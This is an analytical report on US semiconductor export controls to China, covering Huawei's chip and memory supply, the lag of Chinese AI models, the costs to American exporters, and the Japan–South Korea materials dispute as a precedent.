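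Even so, SMIC can probably make enough dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. At a yield of 20%, making the three million dies for 1.5 million chips would take about 9,000 wafers a month, or 15% of its capacity in 2026. Huawei's phones and other chip designers need wafers too. Cambricon, a smaller competitor, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

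High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates where Huawei will get the memory for its 2026 chips:

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese companies can make |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

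Only 16% of these chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half use a slower substitute that is suited to processing a prompt but not to generating the reply. The figures for smuggled memory are speculative, because Epoch inferred them from unusual rises in two distributors' revenue.

Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch expects these to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smugglers and on CXMT, China's leading memory maker, which is expanding quickly from a low base. Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's expected output. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, that could rise to between 12 million and 18 million in 2030, still well below what Epoch expects Nvidia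 to make in 2028.

Epoch estimates that Huawei's output in 2026, including chips with foreign memory, will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reached the same percentage by assuming that Huawei would make two million chips. It projected that the figure would fall to 2% in 2027 even if Huawei doubled production, because Nvidia is both improving its chips and making more of them.

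At least for training, these estimates contradict Huang's claim that Chinese chips roughly equal Nvidia's Hopper generation. The Ascend 950DT does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as an H100, which went on sale in 2022. The two chips have comparable memory bandwidth, so the 950DT comes closer to the H100 when running finished models.

Huawei hopes to get around the lithography limit by stacking one layer of circuits on another. It reports that stacking raised the density of a 2026 phone processor by 54%. Export controls do not cover many of the tools for joining the layers, and Chinese companies have long experience in packaging. But AI chips are larger and hotter than phone processors, and Huawei does not plan a stacked AI chip until 2030.

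### How far behind the models are

Estimates of the gap between the best Chinese and American models in late 2026 range from almost nothing to about nine months. The most precise comes from Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, which reported in October that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on that test, but the result covers only one kind of ability. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, puts it at several months or more.

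Others see a smaller gap. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rated Chinese models "at parity" with those of the G7 and its partners in August, but judged those countries dominant in chips and cloud computing. *US vs China*, an anonymous website, quotes a gap of 2.7 percentage points from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 points in early 2023. Such scores can converge because a test has become too easy to separate the best models, so the lag in months is probably the better guide.

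Chinese developers say that a lack of computing power holds them back. In December 2025 DeepSeek wrote in a technical report that its V3.2 model had less general knowledge than the leading closed models because the company had used less computation to train it. Lin Junyang, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said the next month that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while American labs could devote far more to research. These remarks fit what DeepSeek has done, though a chip shortage is also a convenient excuse for a lab that is behind. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips, could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's chips. FDD Action cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek later trained a model on smuggled Blackwell chips.

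Export controls are only part of the reason for the shortage. Chinese companies would have bought fewer chips than their American competitors even in an open market, because they spend less on AI. Brookings notes that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

### Why a small gap can be compatible with effective controls

A country can have a small fraction of its rival's computing power and still be only months behind, because the frontier moves so fast. Suppose labs in both countries know the same algorithms, and these become four times as efficient each year, as Dario Amodei guessed. Suppose American labs also have two and a half times as many chips each year. Their effective computing power then grows tenfold a year, and the lag of a Chinese lab is:

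lag in years = log(American advantage in computing power) ÷ log(10)

The United States has about seven times China's computing power, which implies a lag of ten months, close to the measured gap. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the research firm Rhodium Group, modelled looser and tighter American policies, and the same formula can be applied to its forecasts.

| American advantage | Rhodium's scenario | Implied lag |
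|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | Looser policy, strong Chinese chipmaking, 2030 | 6 months |
| 5 to 1 | Looser policy and weak Chinese chipmaking, or tighter policy and strong Chinese chipmaking, 2030 | 8 months |
| 12 to 1 | Tighter policy, 2027 | 13 months |
| 17 to 1 | Tighter policy, weak Chinese chipmaking, 2030 | 15 months |

The calculation is crude because it compares countries rather than the individual labs that train models, and it assumes that American discoveries reach China at once. But it shows why controls could have a large effect on the number of chips and a modest one on the lag. Each doubling of the American advantage adds less than four months to the lag.

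Rented chips reduce the lag further for the best-funded labs. ByteDance or Alibaba could rent a large cluster in Malaysia even while most Chinese companies had too few chips. Distillation also helps, because a lab that trains on a better model's answers avoids some of the work of discovering how to produce them. Distillation is much more useful for catching up than for taking the lead.

A country with more chips can also serve more users and run more experiments, even if its best model is no better than a rival's. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that the larger American stock of chips would still matter for the economy. However, FDD Action reports that Chinese models' share of the text that AI models process worldwide rose from about 1% in 2025 to 30% in 2026. Many of these models are free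 to download, so foreign companies can run them on their own chips.

A small gap can also be evidence against the controls. Their supporters want to delay China's progress in AI, and a lead of six to nine months is short compared with the years of lost sales and diplomatic trouble the controls have brought. It is also shorter than the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for from tighter rules. If efficient algorithms, rented chips and distillation will always be available, chip controls will never produce a long lead, however well they restrict chip sales.

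The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* cites DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, as an example of a Chinese lab coming close to OpenAI without restricted chips. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it trained on about 2,000 H800s, chips nearly as good as the H100. R1 therefore shows what a very efficient lab can do with good chips, but it is weak evidence of what the lab could have done without them.

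### What China would have had without controls

Measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how many chips China would have bought without them. Nvidia's sales offer a rough guide. China and Hong Kong provided 26% of the company's revenue in the last financial year before the controls. If China had that same share of the world's AI computing power today, it would have two and a half times what it has now. That figure is probably too high, because American companies have increased their spending so quickly that China's share would have fallen even without the controls.

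The other comparison uses Epoch's finding that China has 18% of the world's AI chips but 10% of the computing power. If its chips were of average quality, it would have 1.8 times as much computing power. But better chips cost more, so Chinese companies might have bought fewer of them. Both comparisons are consistent with China having about half the computing power it would have without the controls, though neither comes close to proving it.

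Stockpiling makes the early effect of a control look smaller than it is. According to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC despite the controls. Epoch says Huawei got them through another Chinese company, Sophgo, which has denied doing business with Huawei. Those dies supplied much of Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025, so its growth in those years is poor evidence of what Chinese factories can do. The memory controls, which BIS announced in December 2024, will likewise limit Huawei fully only once its memory stockpile is gone.

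Because of leakage, the record since 2022 shows only how controls with large gaps perform. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement, including an end to H200 licences, would double the American advantage in 2027 from 6:1 to 12:1. If that is right, the results so far understate what strict controls could do. But a government deciding whether to keep a policy also has to judge how well it can enforce it, and these controls have had gaps from the start.

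China was already building up its chip industry before the controls, which makes their effect harder to estimate. The government published a national chip strategy in 2014 and set up an investment fund that raised about 139 billion yuan, so some of SMIC's progress since then would have happened without any American controls. Yet Huawei, the customer SMIC most needed, bought its best chips from TSMC until 2020. The state has also raised more money since the controls tightened, with about 204 billion yuan for a second fund in 2019 and 344 billion for a third in 2024. This suggests that the controls sped up China's effort to make chips while denying it the tools to succeed quickly.

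The controls may have reduced China's computing power, delayed its models by some months and strengthened its chip industry in the long run. Since 2025, Beijing has also limited the country's computing power itself by refusing some American chips that Washington was willing to license.

### What would settle the question

Better data on a few points would narrow the disagreement considerably:

- **Rented chips.** Cloud companies could report how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. The present estimates differ by a factor of 13.
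- **Who made the parts.** Engineers could take apart Ascend chips from each production run to see whether SMIC or TSMC made the dies and whose memory they contain. That would separate Chinese manufacturing from stockpiles.
- **Working dies per wafer.** SMIC's yields would show whether it is learning to make large chips cheaply or only accepting heavy losses.
- **Training computation.** If Chinese labs disclosed how much computation they used and on which chips, outsiders could see how much of their progress came from better algorithms.
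- **The lag on unpublished tests.** Developers cannot prepare a model for questions they have not seen, so a series of such tests would measure the gap more reliably than public leaderboards.

Two changes will also provide a natural test in 2027. Huawei's stock of foreign memory should be gone, and data centres that serve Chinese companies will need licences from February. If the controls are as important as their supporters believe, Chinese models should fall further behind over the following year or so. If the gap stays at six or seven months even though Chinese labs do lose access to chips, the case for denying China chips will be much weaker. If smuggling and distillation both increase at the same time, the test would again be inconclusive.

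### Military use

The evidence is thinnest on the controls' first aim, keeping advanced chips from China's military. In December 2026, ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* asserted that Chinese companies and the Chinese military had $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips, without giving the military's share.

Public purchasing records show that China's military has wanted American chips. In a 2022 study for Georgetown University, Ryan Fedasiuk and two colleagues searched records from 2020 and identified 97 AI chips that the military had ordered, nearly all designed by American companies. Reuters reported in January 2024 that military bodies, state research institutes and universities had bought small batches of restricted Nvidia chips after the controls began. These purchases show that restricted chips still reached China, but the total can't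 be estimated from public records, which are unlikely to include the most sensitive orders.

It is also unclear what China's military would have done with more chips. It may need only a few thousand, and Chinese chips can do much of the same work, though less efficiently. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services, and that the company appeared more than 150 times in military procurement records. The weights of DeepSeek's models are free to download, so an army unit can run them on a few servers. For that purpose, the quality of China's open models matters more than how many chips the country has, and the controls can affect that quality only by slowing the labs that build the models.

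## What controls cost the exporters, and whether sales would keep China dependent

Any delay to Chinese AI has cost American companies money. Economists have measured some of that cost, mostly for suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS put on the Entity List. Their results are hard to apply to Nvidia, which lost most of its Chinese business during the biggest boom in its history. Jensen Huang's claim that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology is even harder to test, because it concerns what China would have done under a different policy.

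### Suppliers of listed companies

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, studied 156 American companies that supplied Chinese organisations on BIS's restricted lists. For each listing between 2010 and 2022, it used past returns to predict how the supplier's shares would have moved without the listing. Across 250 such events, the shares did about 2.5% worse than predicted over the next 20 days. This amounts to a loss in market value of $857 million for the average company and about $130 billion for all 156.

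Over the three years after a listing, the suppliers' revenue fell 8.6% and their employment fell 6.6% relative to companies of similar size in the same industry that exported to China but had no listed customers. Operating profit dropped by a quarter of its average level, and banks charged them more for loans. Investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly.

The suppliers pulled back from China further than the law required. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed and began 60% to 68% fewer, probably because they feared a buyer might resell to a listed company. They did not find replacement customers in the United States or allied countries within three years.

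The $130 billion is a fall in the companies' market value, so it is not comparable with a year's lost sales. The revenue estimate may be somewhat high because the researchers left out 17 cases in which a customer's first listing had not caused the supplier's largest share-price fall. This tilts the sample towards suppliers that the listing hurt. They report similar but less precise results with those cases included.

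Controls can also damage business they do not cover. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, examined the 2014 American restrictions on exports to Russia. Affected companies later exported less of their other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. Counting only the banned sales would therefore understate the cost.

### Research spending

Advocates of selling to China worry most about research, which Chinese revenue helps pay for. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared research spending at 30 leading chip companies in the two years before and after the controls of October 2022. Spending rose 68% at the companies those controls affected and 27% at the others. After the United States added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019, spending had risen by about 30% in both groups.

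The affected companies included sellers of AI chips and of the tools to make them, so the AI boom helped them far more than it helped makers of car chips. Andreas Schumacher, who wrote the study, offers this explanation himself. His comparison does not measure how much more the companies would have spent with full access to China, but it is evidence that losing Chinese sales did not force them to cut research. Nvidia's research spending rose from $5.3 billion in fiscal 2022 to $12.9 billion in fiscal 2025, while China's share of its revenue halved. In an undergraduate thesis, *The Implications of Semiconductor Export Controls on the Innovation Activity*, Compton (2026) used a more formal comparison and also found no significant effect on research spending.

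*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) estimates that American applicants' patent filings in China fell by 12% to 40% in the restricted fields, relative to other fields. But a company has less reason to patent a product in a country where it cannot sell it, so the fall may have little to do with how much American companies invent.

### Who gained the lost sales

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study by three European Commission researchers, uses monthly trade figures up to August 2024 to estimate that the controls cut American chip exports to China by 21%. This figure excludes most AI chips, because TSMC ships them from Taiwan and customs officers count them as Taiwanese exports. Taiwan was the only other supplier in the study whose chip exports to China fell.

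Other countries' exports of chipmaking tools to China rose 66.2%, or about $11.45 billion a year, with the largest increase from the European Union. American tool exports did not fall by a statistically significant amount, so European and Japanese companies seem to have gained more from extra orders than from taking existing ones from American companies. Chinese factories were stockpiling tools before allied governments tightened their own rules, which would explain this.

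### Industry projections

The chip industry's supporters in Washington often cite much larger losses. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from a think tank partly funded by technology companies, assumes that American companies lose all their chip sales in China, which were $77 billion in 2024. American chip companies spend 17.7% of their revenue on research, so research spending would fall by about $14 billion. The paper also assumes that employment falls in proportion to revenue, which would eliminate more than 80,000 jobs in the industry and almost 500,000 elsewhere.

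All of these results follow from the initial assumption. The Federal Reserve researchers observed what companies did after a control, whereas ITIF calculated what would happen if nobody else bought the chips and research stayed a fixed share of revenue. ITIF calls full decoupling hypothetical, and in its mildest scenario, a 10% loss of Chinese sales, revenue would fall by about $8 billion and research spending by $1 billion. In the model, only $9 billion of the lost $77 billion goes to Chinese chipmakers at first, and more than twice as much goes to South Korean ones, because the sales are divided according to each country's existing market share. The model therefore cannot account for the Chinese government steering orders to domestic companies.

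In March 2020 Boston Consulting Group, which has written several reports with the industry's main association, predicted that the Entity List restrictions then in place would reduce American companies' share of the world chip market by eight percentage points within three to five years. Their share was about 48% at the time and, by ITIF's figures, 50.4% in 2024. The forecast's logic may have been sound, since the AI boom kept the overall share up and BIS had softened the restrictions with licences, but it was a poor guide to whether the industry could withstand the controls.

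### Why a refused sale costs Nvidia little

Nvidia's total revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, 20% more than in the quarter before, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The increase of about $19 billion was larger than Nvidia's revenue from China in all of fiscal 2025, the last year before the H20 ban, which was $17.1 billion.

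The loss looks larger when measured by what Nvidia might be selling in China today. If China still provided 13% of Nvidia's revenue, as it did in fiscal 2025, it would add roughly $17 billion a quarter to the company's sales elsewhere. But Nvidia could earn that only if it had enough chips to supply China as well as its other customers.

Suppose it can make 100 chips in a quarter and Chinese companies want 30 of them. What a ban costs then depends on the other customers:

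| Orders from other countries | Sales if China can buy | Sales under a ban | Sales lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 60 | 90 | 60 | 30 |

Nvidia currently cannot fill even the Chinese orders that Washington allows. Chinese customers have ordered more than six million RTX PRO 5500 cards, a workstation product that needs no licence, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Nvidia reportedly expects to make no more than three million worldwide in 2027, and has told its partners that they might get 5% to 10% of what they asked for. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that the company still forecasts revenue growth of about 75% in fiscal 2028.

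The shortage helps Nvidia replace lost Chinese sales only for chips that other customers want, and few wanted the H20. The H200 could become equally hard to sell elsewhere as buyers move to newer chips. Selling older chips to China would then take fewer chips away from American buyers, although old and new chips would still need the same scarce memory.

A fall in demand would change the position much faster. Secwatch.observer reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy from its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. If cloud companies cut their spending, Nvidia would still owe much of that money and would badly want another large customer. The chip industry has not yet lobbied against the controls while holding unsold stock.

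Other exporters cannot offset refused sales this way. A design-software company can supply as many copies of its program as customers want, so it loses the revenue from each sale it has to refuse.

### Beijing's limits on American chips

Huang's case for selling depends on Chinese companies continuing to buy Nvidia's chips if they can. But the Chinese government's 2014 chip strategy set a goal of building a world-leading industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service.

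Yet by 2022 that strategy had not produced a serious competitor to Nvidia, which according to Huang had held 95% of the Chinese market. The years before the controls are the best historical evidence that open sales can preserve dependence, even when the buyer's government wants to end it.

Beijing began to discourage purchases only after Washington had shown that it might cut off the supply. In July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia announced the H20's return, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security flaws in the chip. Chinese officials later effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product for the Chinese market. The Financial Times reported that Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" had offended some of them. The remark also gave officials who wanted to end China's dependence a good argument.

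The H200 did little better. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes the 600,000 chips waiting there to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology. It also cites a July report that officials would let companies buy some for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted them to prioritize Chinese processors for running finished models.

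This division of labour suits China. Its laboratories get American chips for the work that Chinese chips do worst, while domestic manufacturers keep a large market where they can earn money and improve their software. If Beijing can enforce this division, American sales will add to China's computing power without holding Huawei back much.

The shortage inside China further weakens Huang's argument. By the end of October 2026, dealers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Huawei is short of memory and can presumably sell everything it makes. If so, imported H200s don't reduce its sales, for the same reason that refusing a Chinese order costs Nvidia nothing.

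Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. They have ordered millions of RTX PRO 5500s, even though the chip is not designed for large data centres. Nvidia's software is also part of the H200's appeal, but it is uncertain how much of the demand reflects a preference for that software, because buyers who are short of computing power will take almost any usable chip. Orders may also overstate demand, since buyers who expect to receive a tenth of their order have a reason to ask for ten times what they need.

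### What bans do to Chinese companies

There is better evidence that bans encourage import substitution, the replacement of foreign suppliers with domestic ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied a 2007 American rule on goods that might help China's military. BIS drafted a list of 77 product categories, then dropped 18. The researchers compared Chinese companies that had imported the controlled goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

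Relative to the second group, imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% of their earlier average, and imports from all countries by 55.4%. The affected companies' research spending rose 49.1% and their patent applications 41.3%. Their Chinese suppliers filed more than four times as many patents related to the controlled goods.

These effects are large, but BIS chose the 18 exempt categories partly for their lower military value, so companies importing them may have differed from other importers in ways the researchers could not fully correct for. Patent counts also do not measure whether the new products matched the American ones, and many Chinese local governments were subsidising patent applications in those years.

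Being cut off is still very costly. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa estimate in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (2026) that being put on the Entity List reduced a Chinese company's revenue by 58%, its workforce by 33% and its assets by 36%, though it did not generally threaten the company's survival. All three work for MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government. They could not track business that a listed company had moved to a new affiliate, so the estimates may count some relocated business as lost.

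Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and ended up with about as many suppliers as before. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites similar evidence for AI chips, a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese companies will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026.

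The timing of that growth fits the bans only loosely. Cambricon, whose main business is AI chips, has published accounts throughout the period:

| Period | Cambricon's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 721 million yuan |
| 2022 | 729 million yuan |
| 2023 | 709 million yuan |
| 2024 | 1,174 million yuan |
| First half of 2025 | 2,881 million yuan |

Cambricon's revenue fell slightly in 2023, which suggests that bans on Nvidia's chips were not enough to create a market for Chinese ones. BIS had put the company on the Entity List in December 2022, which cut it off from TSMC, so it may have had willing customers but too few chips. Its sales then rose sharply before the H20 ban of April 2025. Its revenue in the first three months of that year was 1,111 million yuan, almost as much as in all of 2024. Some customers may have expected a ban, but general demand for AI chips and Cambricon's ability to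 get its chips made must explain much of the rise.

A ban on finished chips therefore helps Chinese chipmakers most when they can expand production, as they could while the United States and its allies still let companies sell them many chipmaking tools.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea went through a smaller dispute of this kind. In July 2019 Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three materials:

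- hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans silicon wafers
- photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography
- fluorinated polyimide, a film for flexible screens

Japan said South Korea's own export controls were weak. The South Korean government saw the move as retaliation for court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers. Japan approved some shipments within weeks, but South Korean manufacturers could no longer count on them.

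South Korea quickly replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride. Imports from Japan fell from about $67 million in 2018 to $8 million in 2022, and Japan's share of South Korea's imports of the chemical fell from 42% to 8%. The South Korean company Soulbrain expanded its production of the very pure liquid that chip factories need, and SK Materials began to make the gas in 2020. South Korea had learned to do the purification itself, but it had become more dependent on China, which supplied much of the raw acid and whose share of the imports rose to roughly 80%.

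Photoresist was much harder to replace. Japan's share of South Korea's imports fell only from 93% to 77% over the same four years. Some of that decline did not reduce reliance on Japanese companies, because South Korean companies bought more from a Belgian plant that was a Japanese joint venture. A domestic supplier, Dongjin Semichem, had begun to sell Samsung a resist for EUV lithography by the end of 2022, but only for limited use.

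South Korea's chip factories kept running throughout. A few Japanese companies suffered most of the commercial damage. Stella Chemifa, a leading maker of hydrogen fluoride, reported that its operating profit for July to September 2019 was 88% lower than a year earlier. Photoresist makers kept most of their customers, and one, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, expanded its factory in South Korea. Japan lifted the special requirements in March 2023.

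The hydrogen fluoride case supports Huang's argument. A few months of uncertainty led customers to pay for testing a substitute, and most did not return when licences became available. The photoresist case suggests that customers stay with a product that is hard enough to copy, even after its supplier's government threatened them.

AI chips are closer to photoresist in difficulty, but South Korea never lost its supply of photoresist for long, so the case doesn't show how quickly it would have found a replacement under a real ban. South Korean companies could also buy tools and ingredients from almost anywhere, while China's chipmakers cannot.

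### What would confirm each side

Market shares are weak evidence of buyers' preferences while Nvidia and Huawei can both sell everything they make. Changes in policy or an end to the shortage would provide more useful evidence.

| Event | Result that would support selling | Result that would support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing releases the H200s in Hong Kong | Huawei and Cambricon lose orders and postpone new capacity | They sell all their chips and keep expanding |
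| Demand for AI chips falls outside China | Nvidia cuts research more than chip companies that never relied on China | Its research spending holds up equally well |
| Chinese companies can freely buy enough chips of both kinds | Developers return to Nvidia, and their models run best on its hardware | Developers stay with Chinese chips, or Beijing orders them to |
| Washington alternates between bans and licences | Investment in Chinese chipmaking rises after bans and slows after relaxations | It grows at much the same pace under both |

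Investment is the most informative of these, because companies and governments decide to build a factory years before it produces anything. If no one in China cancels a planned factory because American chips are promised, the promise is unlikely to keep China dependent for long. After the US government's policy reversals on the H20, a Chinese official planning a factory for 2030 would be unwise to rely on such a promise.
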